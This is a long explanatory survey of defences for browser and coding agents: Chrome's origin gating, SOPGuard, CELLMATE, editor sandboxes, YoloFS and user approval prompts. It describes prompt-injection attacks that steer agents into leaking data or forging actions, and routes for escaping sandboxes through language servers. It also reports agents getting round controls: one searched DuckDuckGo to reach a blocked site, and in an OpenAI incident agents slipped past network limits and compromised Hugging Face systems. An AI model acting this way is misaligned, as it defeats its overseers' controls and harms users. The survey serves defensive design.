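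In an open-source file from Chromium (2025), as it stood in about January 2026, Chrome automatically allows navigation within one origin. For any other navigation, it consults fixed lists of blocked and allowed sites, and a block takes priority. A site on neither list needs a further check. Each task has its own set of origins that the agent may visit without another confirmation, but sensitive sites need the user's confirmation even if they are in that set. These checks cover only top-level pages, so they wouldn't stop a page from loading a frame.

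By mid-2026, Chromium's code set these defaults for the agent:

| Function | Default |
|---|---|
| Check navigations to other origins | on |
| Ask the user before opening a sensitive site | on |
| Confirm every navigation to a new origin | off |
| Let the agent's tool requests add new origins implicitly | on |
| Hide other sites' frames in screenshots | off, because the screenshot system it belongs to is off |

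Comments in Chromium's companion file also describe a trial mode in which Chrome queries a server about each new origin but only logs the response. This mode was also off. Chromium's main code still contained tests for origin gating in August, so Google hadn't abandoned the mechanism.

These defaults may differ from what people's browsers do, since Google can change such settings in released copies of Chrome and its servers may vet an origin before the browser receives the agent's request. Still, as of August 2026, the public evidence that Chrome limits where the agent goes and acts is much stronger than the evidence that it limits what the agent reads. Anyone who relies on Chrome to hide unrelated frames should repeat the audit's frame test on the current version, ideally both in an ordinary chat and during an automated task, since Chrome may treat them differently.

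### Labels that follow the data

SOPGuard doesn't restrict the sites an agent may visit. It keeps a database of what the agent has read and produced. Wang and colleagues write each entry as (id, *d*, *O*, *J*), where *d* is a piece of data, *O* is the set of origins it came from, and *J* lists the earlier entries used to derive it. The system works in four steps:

1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text with the page's origin as its label. *J* is empty because the text doesn't derive from an earlier entry.
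2. After each response, SOPGuard has the agent's model identify any new data in the response and the earlier entries that each piece came from. A new piece inherits all the origins of those entries: *O*ᵣ = ⋃ *O*ⱼ, for every entry *j* in *J*ᵣ.
3. Before the agent types text *x* into a page *k*, SOPGuard looks for a matching entry in the database. If there is none, the model infers the sources of *x*. SOPGuard stops the action if *O*ₓ contains any origin other than o(*k*).
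4. A pop-up names the origins involved, and the user can approve or deny the transfer.

Inheritance matters because agents rarely copy text unchanged. An agent might read the user's balance on a bank's page and the rent on a letting agency's page, then calculate how much money will be left at the end of the month. The result carries both labels because it reveals something about the data on both pages, even though neither page shows it.

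Giving every output the labels of everything in the history would be safer, but Wang and colleagues rejected this because it would cause false alarms. For example, after reading the user's mail, an agent could no longer copy text between two parts of a shop's website without triggering a warning about the mail site. SOPGuard therefore relies on the model to identify which sources contributed to each output.

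To test how well models label results with the origins of their data, the researchers gave the agent pages from two to ten origins and had it produce a series of intermediate results. People determined the correct labels. The score was the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of origins that appear in both the model's labels and the correct labels, divided by the number that appear in either. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 averaged at least 0.955 at every setting, and o3 made no errors with up to six origins. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini stayed above 0.9 with up to eight origins. Labelling every result with every origin scored consistently low.

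The coefficient gives the same score to errors with different consequences. If a text came from a bank and a shop but the model labels it with the shop alone, the score is ½, and the agent can type the bank's data into the shop without a warning. If the text came only from the shop and the model adds the bank, the score is also ½, but the user just sees a needless pop-up. An average of 0.955 doesn't show how many errors are leaks and how many are false alarms. Some errors have no effect. For example, if the agent types the text from the bank and the shop into a third site, SOPGuard stops it with or without the bank's label.

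### How well SOPGuard worked

Wang and colleagues added SOPGuard to BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, and tested it on their own benchmark, SOPBench. Without SOPGuard, BrowserOS copied data out of another site's frame in every trial of an ordinary summary task. Under hand-written prompt injections with GPT-5.4 as the model, the violation rate ranged from 3% to 100%, depending on the pair of sites. SOPGuard reduced the rate to 0% with and without an attacker.

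The paper doesn't count a transfer as a violation if the user approves it. Its finding of zero violations therefore shows that SOPGuard interrupted the forbidden transfers, but not that real users would have clicked "Deny".

The result for frames is also slightly puzzling. The paper describes a function that labels whatever a tool reads with the current page's origin, which would give text in a frame the same label as the surrounding page. The zero rate implies that SOPGuard can tell the two apart, but the description of this function doesn't explain how.

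The researchers then attacked SOPGuard's weakest point, the model's judgement about sources. In 100 sampled cases, the text planted on the destination page was also designed to make the model attribute the stolen data to that page. Hand-written attacks had almost no effect. Attacks refined automatically over many attempts raised the violation rate slightly but needed far more queries. The attacker has to steer the agent and get the data mislabelled at the same time, and SOPGuard skips the model's judgement whenever the text already has a matching entry. Wang and colleagues accept that stronger attacks may be possible, particularly on results the agent derives before reaching the destination.

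SOPGuard slowed tasks only slightly, making them take between 2.07% and 5.79% longer. With GPT-5.4 on the Mind2Web benchmark, the average rose from 132.4 to 135.1 seconds. Over five runs, SOPGuard made no statistically significant difference to task performance on Mind2Web, WebArena-Infinity Hard, REAL or the researchers' own set of 100 harmless multi-site tasks. Five runs can't rule out a small loss, but the largest drop in any average score was 0.008. On the researchers' own tasks, the agent succeeded every time with and without SOPGuard.

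Pop-ups may be the main burden on users, but the paper doesn't report how many a person would see in a normal day. It says the extra calls to the model cost money, but gives no amount.

### From a recipe to a shopping basket

The designs differ most clearly on a harmless task. A user who is logged in to both `recipes.example` and `shop.example` asks an agent to take the ingredients from a pancake recipe on the first site and put them in a basket on the second. The recipe page includes a frame with an advertisement from an unrelated company. The last two rows of the table show transfers that the user did not request. Planted text or a mistake by the model could cause them.

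| Step | Trail of Bits' rule | Agent Origin Sets, full design | SOPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the recipe | allowed | allowed if the gate finds the site relevant | allowed |
| Read the advertisement in the frame | not specified | blocked as irrelevant | allowed |
| Open the shop | blocked | allowed if the gate finds the site relevant | allowed |
| Type "flour" into the shop's search box | blocked | allowed | asks the user |
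| Click "Add to basket" | blocked | allowed | allowed |
| Type the user's address from the shop into a comment on the recipe | blocked | blocked, since the recipe site is read-only | asks the user |
| Open the user's webmail and type part of a message into a review at the shop | blocked | blocked if the gate finds webmail irrelevant | asks before typing |

Trail of Bits' rule stops the task when the agent tries to leave the recipe site. The user can get around this by copying the ingredients into a new chat, which is allowed to contact the shop because its list of origins is empty. This is safe because the user chooses exactly what to transfer, but it leaves the user doing work they wanted the agent to do.

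Chrome's full design is the most convenient for this task. The request names both sites, so the gate should readily approve them, and the agent can then fill the basket without interruption. In the simplified first release, the recipe site would presumably have been in the writable set too, so the origin sets would not have stopped the agent from putting the user's address in a comment there.

SOPGuard allows the task but might make it tedious. The paper describes a check on every write and doesn't mention remembering an approval, so a recipe with eight ingredients could produce eight pop-ups. The number might also vary between runs, because once the agent has read the shop's product listings, the word "flour" appears in text from both sites and the model has to decide which one it came from. If it chooses the shop, no pop-up appears. This is harmless for flour, but the source of short, common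 text can be unclear.

### The source of the text and the source of the instruction

Trail of Bits considers it impossible to determine which origin influenced a model's output. Wang and colleagues got good results by asking a model where a piece of text came from. Both can be right because text can come from one site while the instruction to send it comes from another.

In the shopping task, a comment on the recipe page might tell the agent to publish the user's past orders as a review on the shop's site. SOPGuard finds no mismatch, because the orders come from the shop and go back to it. Agent Origin Sets also allow the review, because the shop is writable, although Chrome's critic or a confirmation request might still stop it. Trail of Bits' rule would block it, because the agent has already read the recipe site when it tries to contact the shop.

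This is the cross-origin action forgery from the browser audit. Labels on data do little to prevent it, because a click that cancels an order involves no text. SOPGuard mainly keeps one site's data confidential from other sites. Stopping one site from directing the agent's actions on another requires a further control, or a rule as strict as Trail of Bits'.

SOPGuard has some narrower gaps that developers could probably close. The paper describes checks on tools that type text, but none on the addresses the agent opens, which Chrome treats as a way for data to leave. It also describes labels only for text from web pages. If the agent reads a local file some other way, the text would have an empty set of origins, which never triggers a warning. Trail of Bits' rule would count the file as an origin.

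### How many routes a task needs

The strongest argument against strict separation is that much useful work involves more than one site. One of Berschadski's examples is a finance team whose agent logs in to several billing platforms, downloads the invoices and reconciles them. Trail of Bits' rule would stop this agent at the second platform. A person could run a separate chat for each platform and combine the results by hand, but would save much less time.

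Agent Origin Sets permit the task but allow more routes than it needs. Suppose the task involves five billing platforms and an online spreadsheet. The agent has to type or click on all six sites, so all six are writable. The formula then gives 6 × 5 = 30 permitted routes, but the task needs only the five from the platforms to the spreadsheet. The other 25 include a route from each supplier's platform to every other supplier's, so an attacker who plants text on one platform could try to make the agent collect prices from the rest.

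This is still a large improvement on an unrestricted agent, which could also reach the company's mail and bank. But the protection weakens as tasks involve more writable sites, because doubling the number of these sites roughly quadruples the number of routes between them.

### When the gate gets it wrong

Agent Origin Sets depend on the gate judging relevance correctly. The gate sees no web content, so an attacker can't simply plant text telling it to approve a site. But the planner, which proposes new origins, does read web content. During the shopping task, a hijacked planner could propose an attacker's site with a plausible name, such as that of a grocery discount service. The gate would then have to reject a site that sounds relevant without seeing the page that led the planner to propose it.

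If the gate is too strict, it blocks legitimate tasks. A vague request such as "get what I need for pancakes" doesn't name any site, so the gate has to infer which recipe sites and shops the user would accept. Neither Parker nor Berschadski reports how often the gate wrongly blocks or wrongly allows a site. Parker said Google would tune the gate to reduce friction, but it is unclear whether that would make it more permissive.

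Websites could supply the rules themselves, and a research system called ceLLMate enforces such rules. Roesner and Kohlbrenner object that ceLLMate burdens web developers and works only if the rules are correct.

### Leaks between permitted sites

A rule can correctly allow data to pass between two sites and still let the wrong data through. The user wants the agent to copy flour, milk and eggs from the recipe site to the shop. The agent could also copy the email address from the user's account on the recipe site, and Agent Origin Sets don't distinguish between the ingredients and the address. SOPGuard prompts the user about each, but the pop-up the paper describes identifies a transfer by its origins, so the user would see the same two names for the email address as for the eggs. After approving several ingredients, many people would approve the email address too. Roesner and Kohlbrenner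 cite earlier research in which repeated permission prompts led to less secure behaviour.

Data can also leak without leaving its origin, as Trail of Bits' Instagram attack showed. The firm's rule would permit such a leak even with only one origin on its list. Chrome would also allow it because the origin would be writable, and SOPGuard would allow it because the labels would match. The same problem applies to any service that hosts a user's private documents and strangers' forms at one origin.

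Closing these gaps requires rules for individual pieces of data as well as for sites. Trail of Bits points to CaMeL, a research design from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich that also partly inspired Chrome's critic. In CaMeL, one model plans the task from the user's request alone, while another, which has no tools, processes untrusted content. Each piece of data carries tags for its sources and permitted recipients. A conventional program called an interpreter executes the plan, passes the tags along and checks them before any tool runs. If planted text would cause a confidential document to be emailed to an outsider, the interpreter blocks the email because the outsider isn't a permitted recipient.

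In the shopping task, the ingredients could carry a tag that allows them to be sent to the shop, while the email address would not. The tags also wouldn't depend on a model's guess about where a word came from. But someone has to write the policies on who may receive what, which could be a lot of work for an agent that visits arbitrary websites.

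## Sandboxes and request filters: where to enforce a limit

A developer can enforce a policy on who may receive what by limiting an agent's clicks, its tool calls, the web requests its browser sends, the processes it starts or the files those processes use. Different information is available for a check at each layer. Suppose a user lets an agent shop online but wants no order above 50 dollars. On the screen, placing the order is a click at some position. In the browser's traffic, it is a message to the shop's ordering address. At the operating system level, it is only a browser process sending encrypted data to a server it has already contacted many times, and none of the user's documents change. A spending limit is therefore much easier to enforce on web requests than at any other layer.

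### The semantic gap

*CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a policy that lets an agent click only at the coordinates (246, 1023). The rule makes no sense, because that point may hold an order button on one page and a photograph on the next, and resizing the window can move both. People state rules in terms of what an action means, but the software has to enforce them on events that don't carry that meaning, a mismatch security researchers call the semantic gap.

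Restricting one of the agent's tools by name doesn't enforce the limit either. In an early experiment, Meng and colleagues blocked a browser agent's navigation tool from opening a certain site. The agent instead searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

Limits are easier to enforce in conventional software because it has layers, each with rules written in its own terms. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the operating system can control which folders a browser may write to, while the browser controls which cookies are sent to each site. The operating system couldn't enforce the cookie rules because it has no representation of what a cookie means to a website. An agent turns ordinary language into clicks and tool calls, with no layer in between where someone could state such rules.

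The right limit also changes with the task. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, give the example of a developer who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 on GitLab, a code-hosting service. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and nothing else in GitLab or the browser. An Android app has a fixed purpose, so its maker can list its permissions in advance, but nobody could have listed the agent's permissions before the developer typed the request. If the developer then asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions have to change when the agent's context already contains text from strangers. Clearing the context first would be safe, but it would also erase the agent's record of its work so far.

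### How CELLMATE gives requests a meaning

CELLMATE enforces its rules on web requests. However the agent gets there, an action that changes something on a website ends in a request to the site's server, and the request usually has a fixed meaning. Meng and colleagues built the system as a Chrome extension that works with any browser agent:

1. A website publishes an "agent sitemap", which pairs each kind of request with the name of an action. In their sitemap for Amazon, a request for the cart page means ViewCart, and one sent to the ordering address means PlaceOrder.
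2. The site's developers, or a third party that the user trusts, write policies about these actions. A policy allows an action, denies it, or allows it on a condition.
3. The user states a task. A language model works out which sites the task needs, selects the smallest sufficient set of policies for each, and fills in any values. It reads the user's request and the policy descriptions but no web pages, so text planted on a page can't affect its choice.
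4. The user confirms or adjusts the selection in a dialog. The policies then stay fixed until the user changes them.
5. While the agent works, the extension intercepts each request, looks up its meaning, and allows or blocks it. It blocks actions on sites unrelated to the task by default.

### A purchase capped at 50 dollars

Suppose the user asks the agent to view their Amazon cart and place the order if the total is under 50 dollars. The model should select two policies, one for viewing the cart and one for placing an order with a maximum of 50 dollars. It should leave out the policy for changing the cart, so that even a hijacked agent couldn't replace the coffee maker in the cart with something else.

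When the agent clicks the order button, the extension recognises the request as PlaceOrder and checks whether totalAmount ≤ maxAmount. A total of 38 dollars passes and 62 fails. Exactly 50 also passes, although the user said "under", because the ready-made policy uses "less than or equal to". The user would have to notice this difference in the confirmation dialog.

The order request doesn't contain the total, so the extension has to get it from the checkout page. The sitemap records where on the page the total appears. The extension watches that element and stores its value, since the page is gone by the time the browser sends the order.

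A stored total can be out of date. If the task allows changes to the cart, the agent might increase a quantity and place the order before the page shows the new total. Meng and colleagues reduce this risk with a small program that slows down rapid actions. A complete solution depends on the website, which could, for example, disable the order button until the new total appears.

A cap on each order also doesn't limit total spending, since two 49-dollar orders would both pass and cost the user 98 dollars. The extension can count matching requests, so a policy can allow only one order, but someone has to set that limit.

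### What the CELLMATE tests establish

WASP is a benchmark of prompt injections against browser agents. In trials by Meng and colleagues, its attacks succeeded less than 17% of the time with OpenAI's o1 and less than 7% with the other models, so almost any defence would have appeared effective. The researchers instead wrote scripts that carried out each of WASP's 12 attacker goals on GitLab directly, as if the attacker had complete control of the agent. The goals included stealing access tokens, deleting projects and adding the attacker's own login key. CELLMATE blocked all 12 attacks, using policies drawn from WASP's two ordinary GitLab tasks, commenting on an issue and upvoting one.

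This is good evidence that the enforcement works, because it didn't depend on a model resisting an attack. But all 12 goals required an action that the policies didn't allow. The evaluation left out WASP's Reddit goals, in which the attacker wants the agent to post harmful content and posting is a legitimate action. Similarly, an agent that is allowed to comment on a GitLab issue could put private information in the comment, and CELLMATE would let it through. CELLMATE explicitly doesn't aim to track where data came from or whether a page's text caused an action. Origin labels like SOPGuard's would address part of this gap.

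The researchers tested policy selection on 209 shopping, travel and code-hosting tasks, using three models from 2025. Each model selected exactly the right set of policies in more than 94% of the tasks in every category. Filling in values was harder. On the 32 shopping tasks that needed one, Claude Opus 4.5 got both the policies and the values right in 31, GPT-5.1 in 27 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26. The 50-dollar cap depends on the model filling in the right value, so the confirmation dialog is more important than it would seem from the 94% figure. The tasks were also tidier than many real requests, because the researchers had rewritten them to name the site naturally and include realistic limits. CELLMATE grants no access if the user doesn't name a site.

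A 5% error rate in choosing policies is much less worrying than a 5% success rate for prompt injection. An attacker who can inject text can keep trying until one attempt works, but cannot influence the model that chooses the policies or make it fail on a particular task.

CELLMATE slows browsing slightly. A test of 11 page visits on GitLab took 13.93 seconds without it, 14.94 with a sitemap of 100 entries and 16.02 with 300, an overhead of 7.25% to 15%. Each visit took less than a fifth of a second longer on average, which is small compared with the time a model takes to choose its next action.

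### Depending on every website

Websites bear the larger burden, which is writing and maintaining the sitemaps. Meng and colleagues argue that developers already maintain similar files, such as robots.txt, which specifies the pages that search engines' crawlers may visit. They wrote by hand a sitemap covering 51 GitLab functions, using the site's existing list of web addresses and the code behind each. Third parties could write sitemaps too, much as volunteers maintain the lists that ad blockers use.

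A sitemap needs an update whenever the site changes a relevant address or moves a value such as the total. If the sitemap is incomplete or wrong, the user has only the protection the browser and model already provided. CELLMATE also doesn't check WebSockets, the continuous connections that many sites use for live updates, because their messages often use application-specific formats.

The CELLMATE extension relies on no other extension interfering with its requests. This is a significant assumption because malicious extensions have manipulated several browser agents. Building CELLMATE into the browser would remove the assumption, but only the browser's maker can do that for ordinary users.

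The researchers consider it unlikely that most websites will soon offer agents their own MCP functions, since that would be a large change to the web. A sitemap requires smaller changes to a site, but users still gain little until the sites they use have one. A shop has an obvious interest in stopping agents from giving away its customers' accounts but a weaker interest in helping customers spend less, so third parties may have to provide spending caps.

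### Filtering commands by their text

In code editors, the semantic gap appears at the shell, where a single tool can run any command. Many products check the command's text before running it. According to VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions*, the editor runs common read-only commands automatically but requires approval for commands that delete files. The same page calls this a convenience, "not a security boundary", because the editor may misread a complicated command or miss a disguised one.

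A filter can read a command correctly and still miss what it does, because there are many ways to delete a file and a routine build command can run a script that does anything. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. In 52 of them, a filter judged the command's wording and missed its effect. In 77, a rule covered the agent's built-in file tools, but the agent could do the same thing through the shell. People chose to publish these cases, so they show how the controls fail but can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

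### A sandbox around the agent's commands

VS Code's agent sandbox uses the operating system to limit the files and servers that a command's process can reach, and every process it starts inherits the limits. Enforcement doesn't depend on interpreting the command, so rewording it doesn't get around the limits. The same limits apply when the user approves a command or turns off approval prompts altogether. VS Code lists the feature as a preview on macOS, Linux and WSL2 (Linux running inside Windows), and as experimental on Windows itself.

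The sandbox covers only part of the agent. According to Visual Studio Code, in Copilot sessions with the default tools, it applies to shell commands and the processes they start. It can also be configured to cover MCP servers and language servers (programs that analyse code for features such as autocomplete) if the session starts or manages them. The built-in file tools and other tools that don't run as separate processes are outside the sandbox and depend on VS Code's permission checks instead.

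Turning on the sandbox also doesn't block outbound network access. GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* says the default policy for Copilot allows what common development tasks need, such as installing dependencies and pushing code to a server. It recommends tighter limits if the project is next to sensitive folders, doesn't need the network, or shouldn't use the developer's credentials. Under the default policy, a sandboxed command that can read a secret can also send it over the network. Developers can see the limits in force by entering `/sandbox policy` in a Copilot session, as Visual Studio Code recommends.

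Other editors restrict network access by default. Cursor's *Terminal* describes a sandbox that blocks unauthorised network activity, and Zed blocks all outbound access until the user approves it. The word "sandbox" is therefore a poor guide to whether data can leave the computer.

A list of permitted servers helps, but it reintroduces the semantic gap. Anthropic says Claude Code's sandbox checks the requested server's name against such a list and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. If the list includes a code-hosting site, the sandbox can't distinguish downloading a public library from uploading the company's source code. CELLMATE can make that kind of distinction for browser agents because it checks requests inside the browser, before they are encrypted.

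A permitted server may also pass requests on to others. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts an incident at OpenAI in which agents were working on internal evaluations with some model safeguards disabled. Their sandboxes let them use a shared service that supplied software packages, and the agents used it to get around the network restrictions. They then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without direction from an outside attacker. The paper concludes that the sandbox's boundary had a gap, and rejects the view that sandboxes can't contain capable models. That seems right about this incident, but the standard is hard to meet because everything a sandboxed agent may contact becomes part of the boundary.

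Tight limits can also block legitimate work. In *How can a local AI agent use MLX/Metal unattended on macOS*, a question on Apple's developer forum, a user described using Codex to catalogue video recordings. Ordinary scripts ran unattended within approved folders. Speech transcription needed the Mac's graphics processor, which it couldn't reach from the sandbox, so Codex asked to run that step outside. The user could only stop the work or lift the sandbox for that step, and transcription worked once they agreed to lift it. Zhong and colleagues found that the sandbox suited the task poorly in 41 of their reports, and note that repeated requests of this kind lead people to turn the sandbox off.

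### What the editor runs by itself

A sandbox around the agent's shell doesn't automatically cover programs that the editor starts, because a process inherits its restrictions from the process that started it. If the agent's command starts a compiler, the compiler is restricted too. A language server is normally started by the editor, which is unrestricted. When the agent saves a change to a source file, the language server may respond by running code from the project with all of the developer's access, even though the agent's own process never left its sandbox.

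Zed's *Sandboxing* says that the sandbox covers two of the Zed agent's tools, the terminal and the one that fetches web pages. It doesn't cover language servers, extensions, the editor's built-in Git client, project tasks or the developer's own terminal. Zed warns that a malicious agent could use these to escape the sandbox's limits. Marzouk's IDEsaster attacks use the same kind of route to get around approval prompts.

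Zed closes one such route by preventing sandboxed commands from writing to a project's existing Git settings, even if the user has granted write access everywhere else. Its documentation says other routes remain, and recommends turning off language servers that execute project code and reviewing changes before committing them.

The sandbox GitHub (2026) announced for Copilot in June has a similar scope. It isolates shell commands Copilot starts, and GitHub describes this as a foundation for wider isolation. Running the whole editor inside a container or virtual machine would cover both the language server and the agent. A separate Windows account for the agent wouldn't cover the language server if the developer's own editor then opened the files the agent had changed.

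### Changes that wait for review

YoloFS applies its limits to files. Zhong and colleagues named it after "YOLO mode", the setting in which an agent runs without asking for approval. It is a file system for Linux that sits between the agent's commands and the real files. Suppose an agent builds a project that contains a malicious dependency, a package of other people's code:

1. The build runs without a prompt. YoloFS stages its changes, which means that it keeps them in a separate store and leaves the real files alone.
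2. The dependency's script tries to read the user's login key. YoloFS pauses it and asks the user about that particular file. The user refuses and can make the refusal a lasting rule. Without an answer in time, YoloFS refuses by itself.
3. When the command ends, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted, and which access it was denied.
4. The agent sees that something is wrong, returns to the previous snapshot and tries a different dependency.
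5. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and either commits them to the real files or discards them. The agent can't commit changes or alter the rules.

The researchers call the second step progressive permission because the user adds rules as needs arise instead of having to predict them. It also avoids the weakness of command filters, since a rule about a file applies no matter which command tries to open it.

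YoloFS was tested on 11 tasks in which an ordinary command had a hidden destructive effect, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Claude Code with YoloFS noticed and undid the damage in 8 tasks. In the other 3, it accepted the changes as normal, including those made by a deployment script that copied the source folder and then deleted the original. All three sets of changes were still staged, so the user could have rejected them. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user in one. Codex asked in all 11, but its prompts showed only the command.

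The projects had 10 to 41 lines of code, which makes an unexpected deletion easy to spot. The researchers also didn't test whether people would notice the three remaining cases at the final review. But the real files survived all 11 tasks, including those where the model misjudged the result.

On 112 routine tasks, each a single file operation, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. YoloFS cut the average number of interruptions from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. Codex also averaged 0.4 and completed every task, so YoloFS's advantage over Codex is in what its prompts tell the user. The test program always chose to allow access and not be asked again, so the results measure how often YoloFS interrupts people but not how well they decide. YoloFS read and wrote files about as fast as an ordinary Linux file system.

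YoloFS can restore files to their earlier state, but it can't take back a secret that a program has already read or a message already sent over the network. In the tests, operations inside the project needed no permission, so a password file stored there would need its own rule.

Staging should also help with the language-server problem. An editor working on the real files wouldn't have access to the agent's changes until the user committed them, so it couldn't process them before the review. This works only if both the agent's built-in file tools and its shell commands go through YoloFS, which an auditor should test.

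### Checking the plan before it runs

All of these controls restrict which actions the agent may take, but none tracks where data goes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* matched eleven real attacks on agents with the security principles they violated. Six involved excessive access, but all eleven involved information flowing where it shouldn't have. The cases are the paper's own selection, so the proportions may not be typical, but they suggest that limits on access leave much of the problem unsolved.

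CaMeL and another research design, FIDES, add a layer where software can check these flows. According to Christodorescu and colleagues, the agent first writes its solution as a program. Conventional analysis can then compare the order of the steps and the path of each piece of data with the user's goal. Both designs derive the permitted flows from trusted instructions alone. In the GitLab example, such a system could block a comment that contained an access token. CELLMATE would allow the comment because commenting is a permitted action.

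These designs don't transfer easily to agents that operate web pages, because the designs need tools with definite meanings, such as "send this email to this address", and a click has no such meaning. Meng and colleagues cite one attempt to extend CaMeL to agents that use a computer's screen, but attackers can still alter the interface so that a planned, valid step does something the user didn't intend.

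Planning first also makes an agent less adaptable. An agent summarising issue 745 might discover that the issue depends on another one and usefully decide to summarise both. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that prompt injection works by the same mechanism, since text found during the task changes what the agent does. Fixing the plan in advance therefore restricts both prompt injection and useful changes of plan.

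### Choosing a layer

A sensible way to choose where to enforce a limit is to identify the harm, then find a layer where it can be clearly recognised. An unwanted purchase is recognisable as a web request, and a deleted folder as a change to files. A leaked document may need two layers, one to limit which servers the agent can reach and another to track the data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* observes that narrowing a correctly enforced set of permitted actions never allows something it previously blocked. Adding layers is therefore fairly safe, whereas retraining a model could allow previously blocked actions.

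| Layer | What a rule can express | What it misses | Who must maintain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks and keystrokes | positions on the screen and keys | what the click or key does | whoever wrote the rule, after every change of layout |
| Tool calls and command text | named functions, their inputs and patterns of words | scripts inside an approved command; other ways to get the same result | the agent's developer, and users who add rules |
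| Data flow in a plan (CaMeL, FIDES) | which data may go to which recipient | the effects of tools without a fixed meaning, such as clicks | the agent's developer, and whoever writes the data policies |
| Web requests (CELLMATE) | actions on a site, with conditions such as a price cap | the content of permitted actions; WebSocket messages; local files | the site's developers or a trusted third party, as the site changes |
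| Processes (sandboxes in VS Code, Zed and Cursor) | folders and servers that a command and its child processes may reach | programs the editor starts; the purpose of a request to a permitted server | the editor's maker, and the user or administrator who sets the limits |
| Files (YoloFS) | which paths a program may read or change, and which changes become permanent | network traffic; effects on outside services; secrets already read | the file system's developers, and the user who sets rules and reviews changes |

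## Approvals by the user and by a second model

A request filter can keep an order under 50 dollars, but it can't determine whether the user wants the coffee maker being ordered. The agent's clicks are the same either way, as they are when it copies data between sites. The host therefore can't infer the user's decision from the clicks, and the simplest alternative is to ask the user.

Visual Studio Code's documentation distinguishes approval, which determines whether an action may run, from sandboxing, which limits what the action can reach once it runs. If a developer approves a command that runs a project's tests, the sandbox still determines whether the tests can read the developer's login key. Codex uses both by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox that typically limits the agent to the current project, with the network off, and a separate policy for when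 the agent must stop and ask for approval.

A sandbox does little to stop an action that is harmful because the user didn't consent to it, such as sending an unwanted email through a permitted mail server. Stopping the agent afterwards doesn't recall the email, so the approval step may be the last chance to intervene.

### When Chrome asks

Chrome's agent asks for confirmation at three kinds of moment, according to Parker:

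| Before the agent | What triggers the question |
|---|---|
| opens certain sensitive sites, such as banking or medical ones | a fixed list of sites |
| signs in with Google Password Manager | the sign-in, apparently by a fixed rule |
| completes a purchase, sends a message or takes another consequential step | a model's judgement that the step is consequential |

Parker doesn't explain what triggers the request for approval before the agent signs in. But the password manager supplies the password, and the model has no direct access to it, so Chrome can ask every time without interpreting the page. For purchases and messages, Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause" and that Google is still improving the accuracy of its classifiers.

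If a fixed list of sites determines when the agent must ask the user for approval, planted text can't prevent the request, but sites missing from the list don't trigger one. A user who lets the agent open their bank's site also hasn't approved any particular transfer, and will be asked about one only if the model recognises it as consequential.

In August 2026, Berschadski described the last kind of confirmation more firmly, writing that Chrome requires human approval before "any high-stakes action", such as finalising a contract or sending a mass email. The article doesn't explain how Chrome recognises these actions, so it isn't evidence that a fixed rule has replaced the model's judgement.

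Chrome sometimes asks the user to complete a step rather than approve it. At a payment page, for instance, the agent can stop and hand over the tab. The user sees the shop's own page with the real total, and nothing happens until they act. Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend going further and ensuring that only a real user can take certain sensitive actions.

### Saved and automatic approvals in VS Code

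A coding agent may run dozens of commands in an afternoon, so VS Code offers several ways to reduce approval prompts. According to VS Code, Copilot sessions have three permission levels. Manual permissions, the default, requires the user to confirm anything that existing rules and saved approvals don't allow. Under Assisted permissions, a language model assesses each tool call, and the user decides only on those it doesn't approve. Allow all runs everything without confirmation.

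Under Manual permissions, users can save an approval. For a command, it can cover the exact wording or just the beginning. If it covers the beginning, saving `npm run build` also permits that command with other arguments. For a web request, it covers one host, so approving `https://example.com` doesn't cover its subdomains. Reading and editing a file need separate approvals. An approval saved for "this session" may still apply when the user resumes the session later. Visual Studio Code warns that closing the window doesn't withdraw it.

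Users can also write approval rules in advance. By default, VS Code splits a compound command into its parts and approves it automatically only if every part matches a rule that allows it and none matches a rule that requires approval. According to the documentation, the parser can misread complicated commands, reads some shells' commands with another shell's grammar, and has limited ability to detect commands that write files.

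A rule that requires approval doesn't block anything, since the user can still say yes. In Copilot sessions, the user may not even be asked, because the software that runs the agent can approve read-only or sandboxed commands before it checks the rules. A team that relies on such a rule should confirm that the approval prompt appears. Cursor similarly calls its own automatic approvals best-effort guardrails.

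Approving a web request is also separate from approving the content it returns. VS Code's older Local sessions, which Microsoft plans to remove in February 2027, require one approval before the agent contacts a site and another before the response enters its context. The second approval gives the user a chance to notice planted text. The web tool in Copilot sessions requires only the first approval.

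### How people respond to security prompts

Roesner and Kohlbrenner argue that relying on users to pay attention can't make a browser safe. They cite three studies of older security prompts.

In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007), Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues asked 67 customers of one bank to do routine tasks on its website while the signs of an attack grew more obvious. The researchers first removed the browser's signs of an encrypted connection, and all 63 people whose responses they could verify still entered their passwords. Next they removed the picture each customer had chosen as proof that the site was genuine, and 58 of 60 entered their passwords. Finally they showed a full-page warning that advised people to leave, and 30 of 57 continued.

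In *You've Been Warned*, Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) had 60 people buy things online and then sent them fake emails that appeared to come from the shops. Of those who saw a warning that interrupted them, 79% heeded it. Firefox's warning protected all 20 of its users, but 9 of the 20 people assigned to Internet Explorer's interrupting warning gave their details to a fake site. A smaller Internet Explorer pop-up was no more effective than no warning, as 9 of 10 people in each group gave their details.

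In the third study, Motiee, Hawkey and Beznosov (2010) examined how people use User Account Control, the Windows feature that prompts the user for approval before a program gets administrator rights.

Egelman and colleagues' results are more encouraging than Roesner and Kohlbrenner's summary because they show that a well-designed interruption can work. They also help explain why Internet Explorer's warning often failed. Half of the people in the Internet Explorer group said they had seen the warning before, probably because it resembled a milder one that appeared on sites they trusted. People who recognised a warning were less likely to read it fully and more likely to ignore it.

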